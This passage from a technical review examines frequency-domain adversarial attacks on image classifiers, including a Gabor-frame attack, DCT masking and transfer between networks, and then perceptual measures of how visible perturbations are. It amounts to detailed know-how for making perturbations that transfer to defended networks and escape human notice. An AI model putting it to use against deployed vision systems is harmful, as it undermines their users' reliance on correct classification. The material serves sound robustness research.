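AdvDrop (2021) works in small DCT blocks and, as Long and colleagues describe it, removes detail from the image instead of adding a pattern. SSAH (2022) changes only high-frequency components. Kouni and colleagues list it among the attacks based on wavelets, which are short waves used to represent both where a pattern occurs in an image and how fine it is. Wang and colleagues did not include either attack in their 2026 tests of untargeted attacks, so neither has a transfer figure measured under the same conditions as spectrum simulation.

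### The Gabor-frame attack

The most recent attack of this kind comes from Kouni and colleagues (NeurIPS 2026). They object that most frequency attacks insert a transform into the gradient but keep an ordinary limit on pixels, so the transform is not part of the problem the attack is meant to solve. Their attack uses the transform to define the limit.

The transform is a Gabor frame. A Gabor pattern is a wave multiplied by a window, a smooth bump that fades to zero at both ends, and a frame is a set of patterns from which every image can be built. Unlike the DCT, a frame can contain more patterns than the image has pixels, so the patterns overlap and are not all perpendicular. The matrix $\Psi$ measures how strongly a perturbation $\delta$ matches each pattern, and the limit applies to a weighted sum of the squared matches:

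$$\delta^\top M_D\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2, \qquad M_D=\Psi^* D\,\Psi$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ gives less weight to patterns that largely duplicate others, so that they aren't counted several times. The set of allowed perturbations is an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere. Suppose there are only two pixels, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and $M_D$ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first pixel can then change by at most 0.5 and the second by at most 2.

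At each step, the attack moves in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest for a given amount of this allowance. That direction is $M_D^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient, so the attack favours directions that the limit counts lightly. If the step leaves the ellipsoid, the attack moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside it, which is

$$(I+2\lambda M_D)^{-1}\delta$$

for a positive number $\lambda$ that a simple search can find. Kouni and colleagues prove that this projection is correct, and they run 20 steps.

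They chose Gabor patterns because these can capture edges and textures at particular places and resemble the responses of cells early in the visual system. Their settings make little use of this flexibility. For each line of 224 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, the published definition gives 448 patterns but only two frequencies. One set has a smooth bump at each position, and the other has the same bump with signs that alternate from pixel to pixel. The window is also as wide as the line.

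For the transfer tests, they made perturbations on each of several networks and tested them on the others. The comparison covers ordinary networks and networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The two baselines were AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks for measuring a network's robustness, and a projected gradient attack that uses the Fourier transform. Both had L∞ limits on pixels. The figures are average success rates in per cent over all pairs of different networks:

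| Images and baseline pixel limit | Networks | Gabor frame | AutoAttack | Fourier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4 | ordinary | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 | defended | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, 8 | ordinary | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 8 | defended | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | ordinary | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | defended | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
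| CIFAR-100, 16 | ordinary | 96.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | defended | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

The Gabor attack leads in every row, often by 30 points or more on ImageNet. This result is less striking because the attacks were not equally large. The pixel limits in the first column apply only to the two baselines. For the Gabor attack, Kouni and colleagues sized the ellipsoid to have the same volume as the set allowed by the pixel limit.

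Two limits with the same volume can allow changes of different sizes. In the example with two pixels, the ellipse has the same area as a circle of radius 1 but allows a change twice as long in one direction. In an image with many thousands of pixel values, an ellipsoid can extend very far in many directions and keep the same volume by being thin in others. The attack favors the long directions because the limit gives changes in those directions less weight. The tables do not include the average pixel change or L2 norm of the finished perturbations, so they do not show how much of the attack's lead comes from larger changes to the images.

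It is also odd that the Gabor attack gained so little from a looser limit. When the limit doubled on ImageNet, AutoAttack gained more than 10 points on both groups of networks, while the Gabor attack gained 0.9 on the ordinary ones and 0.1 on the defended ones. On the defended CIFAR-100 networks, the Gabor attack lost 1.3 points. Its perturbations may already have been so large at the smaller limit that enlarging them made little difference. Kouni and colleagues note that the baselines improve but don't explain why their own attack hardly changes.

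The baselines are also weak for a test of transfer. AutoAttack is designed to find errors in the network it attacks, not to transfer to others. The study has no comparison with spectrum simulation or any of the strong pixel-space attacks. It also lacks the most informative control, an attack with an ordinary L2 limit of equal volume, so its results cannot separate the benefit of the Gabor patterns from the benefit of dropping the L∞ limit.

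Kouni and colleagues describe their experiments as support for the theory, not as an exhaustive benchmark. They established a sound way to run an attack under a limit defined by overlapping patterns. Their broader claim, that an attack transfers better because it solves a well-defined problem in the transform domain, has less support, since that problem still contains only the surrogate's loss.

### Why the choice is not between pixels and frequencies

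Perturbations from spectrum simulation may contain any mixture of frequencies, but they satisfy the same pixel limit as those from MI-FGSM, so the two can be compared in the same benchmark. A perturbation with limits on its frequency coefficients may exceed a pixel limit of 16 at some points while leaving much of the image almost unchanged. To compare it with pixel-bounded perturbations, a researcher has to match the attacks on another measure, such as success rate, L2 norm or image quality, and the ranking can depend on which measure they choose.

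An attacker separately chooses how to compute the gradient, which frequencies the perturbation may contain, and whether to limit it by DCT coefficient, by pixel, or by both. Wang, Feng and colleagues show that these choices can be combined freely. Their strongest frequency attack computes gradients using diverse inputs (a pixel-space transformation) and then changes the DCT coefficients. An attacker could also compute gradients using spectrum simulation and apply any of these limits.

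## Which frequencies transfer, and to which networks

Attackers who confine a perturbation to one frequency band are usually advised to choose low frequencies, on the grounds that these transfer and high ones do not. However, *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that earlier attacks concentrated too much on low frequencies and that disrupting high ones could help. Kouni and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it remains unclear which frequencies an attack should rely on. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2021 and comes from networks that are now old.

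### Masks on the perturbation

The advice comes largely from Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), but their finding was narrower. They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with an L∞ limit of 16 and one or ten steps. They masked the DCT of the perturbation to keep only the lowest, middle or highest frequencies, or a random selection. All four masks kept the same number of coefficients. At one setting, the low mask kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or 18.3% of the coefficients.

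The random mask was the control. If low-frequency attacks worked only because they have fewer directions to search, a random mask of the same size should have worked equally well, but the low-frequency mask beat it and the other two masks in every setting.

Whether the low mask also beat an attack with no mask depended on the victim network:

- **An ordinary network (NASNet-Large).** The low mask gave no improvement when the surrogates were ordinary networks too.
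- **An adversarially trained network (a version of Inception-ResNet-v2).** Low-frequency perturbations transferred much better than unrestricted ones.
- **The same adversarially trained network behind a preprocessor.** Sharma and colleagues tried four preprocessors from the top entries in a 2017 defence competition. These added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations.

These results are for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks did not transfer to the defended networks even with a limit of 32, with or without the low mask.

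Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one, so the defences had mainly removed weaknesses at other frequencies. However, the masks may have allowed perturbations with somewhat different L2 norms, even though they had the same number of coefficients and the same L∞ limit.

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The victim here was an adversarially trained network with a clean error of 12.9%, and the L∞ limit was 8. The figures are success rates in per cent, corrected for clean error, so they cover only the images that the victim could otherwise read:

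| Lowest frequencies kept in each direction | White-box | From another adversarially trained network | From an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 47.9 | 28.9 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Discarding high frequencies never helped, and perturbations from the ordinary network hardly transferred. The low frequencies still contributed more than their share of the attack's success. With only the lowest 8 frequencies in each direction, a sixteenth of the coefficients, the attack kept more than half of its white-box success and about half of its transfer from the adversarially trained surrogate.

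Deng and Karam's results are a counterexample to the claim that high frequencies do not transfer. They made universal perturbations on each of five undefended ImageNet networks (two VGGs, two ResNets and GoogLeNet) and tested each one on the other four networks. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the fooling rate was 50.0% for the ordinary pixel-limited attack, 55.8% for middle frequencies alone, 60.5% for middle and high frequencies together, and 59.2% for all frequencies.

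The first figure is hard to compare with the rest, because the limits on coefficients allowed larger changes than the limit on pixels. The last two can be compared more fairly. The all-frequency attack could change low frequencies as well as middle and high ones, but it transferred no better than the middle-and-high attack. Evidently, a perturbation can transfer well between ordinary networks without low frequencies. They may still help, though, since the perceptual limits left most of them little room to change.

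### Sensitivity maps and the use of high frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a single wave of that frequency, with a random sign, to each image and recording the error rate. The method doesn't require gradients, and it produces a map of the frequencies that cause errors.

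On CIFAR-10, an ordinary Wide ResNet was highly sensitive to waves of L2 norm 4 at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained copy was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. In a test with random noise of norm 8, confined to a square of the three lowest frequencies in each direction, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

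An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet was also sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies tested. Some waves of norm 15.7 reduced its accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and some of norm 24 reduced it to below 10%. An attacker could use such a wave without a surrogate.

These networks respond to fine detail because it helps them classify images. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) splits each image's Fourier spectrum at a chosen radius and argues that convolutional networks use the part outside it, which people barely notice. Yin and colleagues tested this by training ImageNet networks on filtered images. Networks trained only on high frequencies reached over 50% accuracy, using patterns so faint that the researchers had to rescale them to see them. Networks trained only on very low frequencies, which left images looking like blobs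 of colour, exceeded 30%.

Both bands therefore contain information about the label, and a network may learn to use either, so adversarial weakness is unlikely to come from the same band in every network.

### Does the vulnerable band depend on the dataset?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. For ResNet-18 networks, they computed the gradient of the top label's score with respect to the perturbation, converted it to DCT coefficients, and averaged these over each validation set. They also ran separate attacks restricted to each of the 64 frequencies of an 8 by 8 block. The L∞ limits were 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of 64 by 64 pixel images.

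On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was most vulnerable at high frequencies, but after adversarial training it was most vulnerable at low ones. On both ImageNet sets, the ordinary networks were already most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the pattern.

Another experiment removed frequencies from the images during training. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

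Image size could instead explain this pattern. Sixteen waves across an image is the highest frequency a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can hold, but a low frequency for a 224-pixel photograph. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images, retrained, and report that the pattern remained. It also held for VGG-16 and under an L2 limit. However, all these attacks were white-box, so the experiments show which frequencies each network is vulnerable to, but not whether the perturbations transfer to other networks.

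Their ImageNet result is compatible with the map of Yin and colleagues, even though ResNet-50 resisted only the lowest frequencies in that map. The map covers only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies, up to about one wave every seven pixels. In 8 by 8 blocks, this range lies within the lowest quarter of the frequencies, so the frequencies that ResNet-50 failed to resist in the map count as low in the blocks.

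### Convolutional networks and transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant recent test in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They perturbed images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without restricting the perturbation's frequencies, then passed both the perturbed and the clean images through a low-pass filter that they gradually widened. At each width, the gap in accuracy between the two sets shows how much harm the perturbation does with the frequencies the filter lets through.

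For four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet), the gap on CIFAR-10 was near zero when the filter passed only low frequencies. As the filter widened, accuracy on the perturbed images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the filter let in higher frequencies. For three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), the gap was already 10 to 20 points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that middle and high frequencies reduce accuracy in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies do so in transformers.

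If this is right, a perturbation from a convolutional network puts much of its strength at frequencies where a transformer responds less, which would help explain the poor transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT. There are two reasons for caution. First, if a network can't classify heavily blurred images, a perturbation can't lower its accuracy further, so a gap near zero does not prove that the low-frequency part of the perturbation is harmless. Transformers that classify blurred images better would show a gap sooner. Second, researchers usually enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels for networks such as ViT-B/16. If Chen and colleagues did so, nearly all the image content was in the lowest seventh of the frequency range, which could itself shift the vulnerable band to lower frequencies.

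A better test leaves the image intact and replaces only some of the perturbation's frequencies with clean ones. Chen and colleagues ran this test on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, and accuracy fell gradually as they included more of the perturbation's frequency bands. Running the same test on transformers would help settle the comparison.

Their results are also hard to reconcile with the dataset argument. On Tiny ImageNet, they found that middle and high frequencies were the harmful ones for convolutional networks, whereas Maiya and colleagues had found low to middle ones. The blurring problem could explain this difference too, because Maiya and colleagues restricted only the perturbation, not the image.

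### How shared sensitivity would produce transfer

Kouni and colleagues note that researchers often attribute the transfer of frequency-domain attacks to spectral biases that networks share. The argument has four steps:

1. Networks train on the same or similar photographs, so the same patterns help all of them predict labels. Similar architectures also make some patterns easier to learn than others.
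2. Each network's output comes to depend heavily on the frequency bands that contain those patterns, and its input gradient is large there.
3. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient puts much of the perturbation into those bands.
4. The victim also responds strongly in those bands, so the perturbation changes its output.

The last step needs more than a shared band. An orthonormal transform preserves dot products, so the cosine between the two networks' gradients splits into a sum over bands:

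$$\cos\theta=\sum_b s_b\,v_b\cos\theta_b$$

Here $s_b$ is the length of the surrogate's gradient in band $b$ as a fraction of its whole length, $v_b$ is the same for the victim, and $\cos\theta_b$ is the cosine between the two gradients within that band. Even if both networks rely on the same band, the perturbation does little on average unless they also respond to similar patterns inside it.

Suppose the gradients of two 224-pixel networks lie entirely within the lowest 28 frequencies in each direction but are otherwise unrelated. The typical cosine between them rises from 0.0026 to about 0.021, because the gradients now have only 2,352 dimensions. This is an eightfold increase, but still far below the 0.1 in the earlier worked example.

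The formula can also reproduce the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found. Suppose the cosine is 0.1 within each of two bands, low and high, and the surrogate is an ordinary network with $s$ = 0.6 in the low band and 0.8 in the high band.

| Victim network | $v$, low band | $v$, high band | Cosine, unrestricted step | Cosine, low-band step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
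| Adversarially trained | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The full step and the step without the high band have the same L2 length, so discarding the high band moves its share of the perturbation to the low band. This helps the attacker against the adversarially trained victim, where the high band was already useless. Against the ordinary victim, it gives up high-frequency changes that both networks respond to.

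The maps of Yin and colleagues show a different kind of sensitivity. If a wave causes errors with either sign, a linear approximation can't explain them, because it predicts opposite effects for opposite signs. With perturbations that large, sensitivity to the same frequency band may be enough for errors to transfer between networks.

Evidence that networks are sensitive to the same frequency bands is mixed. Long and colleagues found that saliency maps differed between networks, which is evidence against it. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but that these frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

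Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, changed the victim's use of frequencies directly by replacing the first layers of several networks with a fixed DCT of 8 by 8 blocks. They trained the networks on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and attacked them with perturbations from an ordinary VGG-11. The change hardly affected clean accuracy. With an L∞ limit of 0.1 (about 26 grey levels), it raised accuracy under attack from 52.2% to 72.2% for ResNet-18 and from 60.8% to 72.8% for DenseNet, but only from 63.6% to 65.8% for EfficientNet.

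Liao and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of low frequencies. Another possible explanation is that the modified networks had less in common with VGG-11, whose early layers are learned filters. Either way, a network's first layers can affect transfer considerably.

### Shared response or mere survival

Smooth perturbations might transfer simply because they survive when a victim network shrinks or smooths its input, while most of a high-frequency perturbation is lost. For example, averaging each 2 by 2 group of pixels leaves a uniform change of one grey level untouched but reduces the peak of the finest 8 by 8 DCT pattern from about 1.9 grey levels to less than 0.1.

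This probably contributed to the results with preprocessors, one of which was a median filter. But low-frequency perturbations also did better against the adversarially trained network with no preprocessor, so surviving preprocessing can't be the whole explanation. The network's own early layers may smooth the image, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

Three measurements would separate them:

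- **Equal strength on arrival.** Researchers could measure how much of each band remains after the victim's preprocessing and scale the perturbations so that every band arrives equally strong. If low frequencies lose their advantage, survival explains it.
- **Random smooth patterns.** A random pattern with the same spectrum and norm survives filtering just as well but contains nothing learned from the surrogate. If it fools the victim less often, the two networks must share more than a tolerance for smooth changes.
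- **Cosines within each band.** The shared-response account predicts that gradients align above the chance level in the bands that transfer.

Sharma and colleagues' random masks do not provide the second control, because they change the spectrum as well as the number of coefficients. Yin and colleagues' noise tests come closer, but they do not compare the noise with perturbations made on a surrogate model in the same band.

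### The spectra of pixel-space perturbations

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, then averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Perturbations from the ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those from the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. The choice of surrogate can therefore influence which frequencies a perturbation contains, even when the attack doesn't use a frequency transform.

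An even spread explains why many papers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Natural images have little strength at high frequencies, so an evenly spread perturbation stands out there. Chen and colleagues took the ratio of the spectra of perturbed and clean images and found the largest differences at middle to high frequencies, as an even spread would produce. There are also more high frequencies than low ones, so with an even spread, the low mask that keeps 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction would contain only 18% of the perturbation's squared length.

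TI changes this spectrum by blurring the gradient before each step. Blurring with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

With $\sigma$ = 2 pixels, a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps about 93% of its strength, one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%. Taking the sign then adds back some high frequencies, but most of the step remains at low ones, so more of the allowed pixel change goes into low frequencies.

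Sharma and colleagues saw the same trends when they blurred the perturbation with a Gaussian filter instead of applying a DCT mask. The blurred attack had an advantage over the unrestricted attack against defended networks, but not when transferring between ordinary ones. This is consistent with TI's weak results on ordinary networks in the 2026 benchmark, but the support is only indirect because TI blurs the gradient rather than the finished perturbation.

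### What holds across datasets and architectures

The best-supported pattern is that adversarial training leaves networks relatively vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. This holds on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports further studies that found the same. An attacker can exploit this on ImageNet by discarding the perturbation's high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, discarding them weakened the attack, even though the low frequencies were the most useful to keep.

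For ordinary victim networks, the evidence doesn't support a general preference for low frequencies. Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies gave no advantage on ImageNet, and middle and high frequencies transferred well among five convolutional networks. The most vulnerable band varies with the dataset and probably with the architecture, but Maiya and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about which band it is even for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet.

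The largest gap in the evidence concerns transformers. The spectral difference that Chen and colleagues report comes from perturbations tested on the networks they were made for, so for now, advice about which frequencies to use against a transformer rests on white-box evidence. A direct test would be to make perturbations of equal L2 norm in each frequency band on a convolutional network, measure their success on a transformer, and then repeat this in the other direction.

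## How visible a perturbation is

An L∞ limit of 16 lets every pixel value change by up to 16, but some of these changes are easier to see than others. The just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a viewer can detect, depends on how coarse the pattern is, what part of the picture it covers, whether it alters brightness or only colour, and how far away the screen is. Detection near this threshold is partly luck, so experimenters define the JND by a success rate. If viewers have to say which of two images contains the change, they would be right half the time by guessing, so the chosen rate might be 75%.

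### Pattern size and viewing distance

Spatial frequency, as the eye meets it, is the number of light and dark waves in one degree of visual angle, which is about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. People see contrast best at a few cycles per degree and less well at both higher and lower frequencies. Deng and Karam took their limits on DCT coefficients from a model of this curve by Ahumada and colleagues, in which the smallest visible difference in luminance, $T$, is

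$$\log_{10}T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\,(\log_{10}f-\log_{10}f_{\min})^2$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the pattern, $f_{\min}$ is the frequency that is easiest to see, $T_{\min}$ is the threshold at that frequency, and $K$ sets how steeply the threshold rises on either side. The angle $\theta$ is 0 for horizontal and vertical waves and 90 degrees for DCT patterns that vary equally in both directions. With $r$ = 0.7, those diagonal patterns need about 43% more contrast than horizontal or vertical waves to be visible.

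A second formula turns the threshold into a JND for a DCT coefficient:

$$t=\frac{255\,T}{2\,a_1a_2\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})}$$

The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from the DCT (√(1/8) for frequency 0, otherwise 1/2), and $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the screen's maximum and minimum luminance. Deng and Karam assumed a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre and a viewer 60 cm away, so each pixel covers 0.03 degrees. On a mid-grey image, the easiest wave to see then has about 5.4 cycles per degree and repeats every six pixels.

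The same formula gives the JNDs for a viewer twice as far away:

| Pattern in an 8 by 8 block | JND at 60 cm | JND at 120 cm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), half a wave across the block | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| (0, 2), one wave across the block | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| (7, 7), the finest | 34 | about 620 |

Suppose one perturbation adds 10 to coefficient (0, 2) and another adds 10 to (7, 7). They have equal energy, but at 60 cm the first is more than twice its JND and the second is less than a third of its JND. This is why soft blotches can be easier to see than fine noise of the same energy. Moving back to 120 cm makes the finest pattern about 18 times harder to see and the coarsest one in the table almost three times easier. Enlarging the image on the screen has the same effect as moving closer, so a claim that a perturbation is invisible means little without the viewing distance and image size.

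The thresholds apply to one pattern at a time. The eye combines faint changes across patterns and neighbouring blocks, so a perturbation can be visible even if every coefficient stays below its JND.

### Texture, brightness and colour

Busy backgrounds hide changes that would be obvious on smooth ones, an effect called masking. Wang, Feng and colleagues calculate a JND for each pixel from a texture term $TM$ and a brightness term $LA$:

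$$J=TM+LA-0.3\,\min(TM,LA)$$

The subtraction allows for overlap between the two effects. Four directional filters and an edge detector supply the texture term, which is close to zero where the image is smooth. The brightness term depends on the average grey value $b$ around the pixel:

$$LA=\begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{b/127}\right)+3 & b\le 127\\[2pt] 3(b-127)/128+3 & b>127\end{cases}$$

The paper prints the first line without its final 3, which would make the threshold zero at mid-grey. The commonly used version includes the 3.

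A patch of clear sky with a grey value of 200 has no texture, so its JND is the brightness term alone, about 4.7. A patch of grass with a grey value of 100 and a texture term of 15 has a JND of about 18.4. A change of 16 is more than three times the JND on the sky but below it on the grass, so a pattern kept within one uniform limit can be visible in the sky of a landscape photograph and hidden in the grass.

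An attacker can turn these thresholds into a constraint by requiring $|\delta_i|\le\alpha J_i$ at every pixel $i$, or $|\mathcal{D}(\delta)_k|\le\lambda t_k$ for every DCT coefficient $k$. With $\alpha=1$, the sky pixel may change by up to 4.7 and the grass pixel by up to 18.4. Deng and Karam's coefficient limits vary with frequency but not with the texture of a particular block. Wang, Feng and colleagues multiply the frequency threshold by a second factor for local contrast, so their limits are higher in textured blocks.

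The brightness formula gives dark areas the highest thresholds, up to 20 on black. However, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an informal observation that the attack exploited dark regions, where a small change can look larger. The screen and the room probably account for some of the difference. Elsayed and colleagues tested people in dimmed light, whereas reflections in a bright room make dark greys harder to tell apart.

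Colour matters too, because the eye sees fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution for this reason. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Adding 16 to all three channels raises brightness by 16, while adding 16 to red and blue and subtracting 16 from green lowers it by only 2.8. Both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms. If the sign of the change flips from pixel to pixel, the second change will be much harder to see. If the sign stays the same over a broad area, the second change shows up as a tint, and Deng and Karam's low-frequency perturbations mostly produced false colours.

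Wang, Feng and colleagues set their pixel limits by calculating the just-noticeable difference (JND) from a greyscale copy of the image and applying it to every channel. Blue therefore gets the same limit as green, even though green contributes about five times as much to brightness.

### Measures of likeness between two images

**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the square root of the average squared change per pixel value:

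$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

A higher figure means a smaller change. If every value moves by 16, the PSNR is 20·log₁₀(255/16), or about 24.05 dB, the lowest figure possible under an L∞ limit of 16. Other perturbations within that limit score much higher:

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | RMS change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 16 | 16 | 24.05 dB |
| Values move by about 10 | 10 | 28.1 dB |
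| A quarter of the values move by 16, the rest not at all | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| One value moves by 16 | 0.04 | 75.8 dB |

PSNR doesn't depend on where the change is or what pattern it forms. An attacker could brighten a 50-by-50-pixel square in the middle of a clear sky by 11 levels and still score just over 40 dB, although most people would see the square at once.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images, usually 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. For one window it is

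$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants, normally 6.5 and 58.5. Identical images score 1. SSIM captures some of the effect of masking. Noise with an RMS change of 8 and no relation to the image beneath it scores about 0.49 on smooth sky with a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.98 on grass with a standard deviation of 40. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases.

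SSIM can understate how visible smooth, low-frequency perturbations are. If a blotch wider than the SSIM window raises the sky's pixel values from 150 to 166, SSIM is still about 0.995 in the middle of the blotch, because only the means differ. The usual version also works on greyscale, so it misses changes in colour.

**LPIPS**, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a neural network and compares their internal features:

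$$\text{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x+\delta)_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the normalised output of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and the weights $w_l$ are trained on people's judgements of similarity. Lower scores are better. Adversarial perturbations are designed to change network features, so one that people can barely see may still get a high score. An attacker who includes LPIPS in the loss can also lower the score without necessarily making the change harder to see.

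**Colour difference (ΔE)** is a distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look about equally different:

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}$$

The three terms are the change in lightness, the change along a green-red axis and the change along a blue-yellow axis. Later versions of the formula serve the same purpose. Brightening mid-grey from 128 to 144 gives a ΔE of about 6, whereas a ΔE of about 2 is just noticeable between large flat patches. Averaging ΔE over pixels ignores how the changes are arranged, so a uniform brightening of 16 scores about the same as a fine chessboard of +16 and −16, even though the chessboard is much harder to see from a distance.

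**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. It summarises the features that an Inception network computes for each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID does not measure how far any one image has moved from its original. If a set of photographs were compared with a shuffled copy of itself, so that each photograph was paired with a different one, the FID would still be 0. FID also relies on a type of network that attackers often use as a surrogate.

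### Whether people notice

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people to test how visible perturbations are. Each person saw ten bird photographs, each in a clean version and four perturbed versions with L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and judged the 50 images separately. The perturbations came from either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. People did poorly at limits of 1 and 2, spotted most perturbations at 4, and spotted more than 80% at 8. Most transfer studies use a limit of 16, twice the largest tested here.

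These people had seen examples beforehand, so they knew what to look for, and they saw each bird several times, which made comparison easier. Four in five of the images were perturbed, and answering "perturbed" every time would have caught all of them. But the poor results at 1 and 2 show that people didn't do this.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* takes from earlier work the rule of thumb that people don't perceive a change when PSNR is above 40 dB and SSIM is above 0.985. The survey's results fit this rule. With a limit of 2, PSNR is always at least 42.1 dB. With a limit of 4, it falls to 36.1 dB if every value changes by the full 4. A PSNR above 40 dB doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible, as the bright square in the sky shows.

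Attacks with the same limit also differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that handle both images and text, reports two tests with viewers. In one, people looked at 25 clean images and 25 perturbed by the paper's own attack. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Both figures are well below the 80% in the bird survey, although the images and instructions also differed.

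In the other test, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16. Every image was perturbed, but the experimenters told participants that exactly half were and asked them to choose the 20 most perturbed. Participants chose 84% of the images from the most visible attack, 54% from the next and about 30% from each of the other two. These rates had to average 50% however visible the perturbations were, so they rank the attacks against each other but don't measure how often a viewer would notice any of them.

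Perturbations of the same size can differ in visibility. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared perturbed images with controls to which they added the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Mirroring preserves the norms, and also PSNR unless pixel values are clipped, but viewers found the unmirrored versions more distorted. This is probably because the original perturbation lines up with edges in the photograph, and mirroring breaks that alignment.

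### Perturbations that shift people's choices

People may notice a perturbation without changing their minds about what the picture shows, and they may respond to one that they would dismiss as noise. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for neural networks could influence what people see. They used an ensemble of ten convolutional networks, each preceded by a layer that imitates the retina's blurring, to perturb images from one class towards another with an L∞ limit of 32. The class pairs were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

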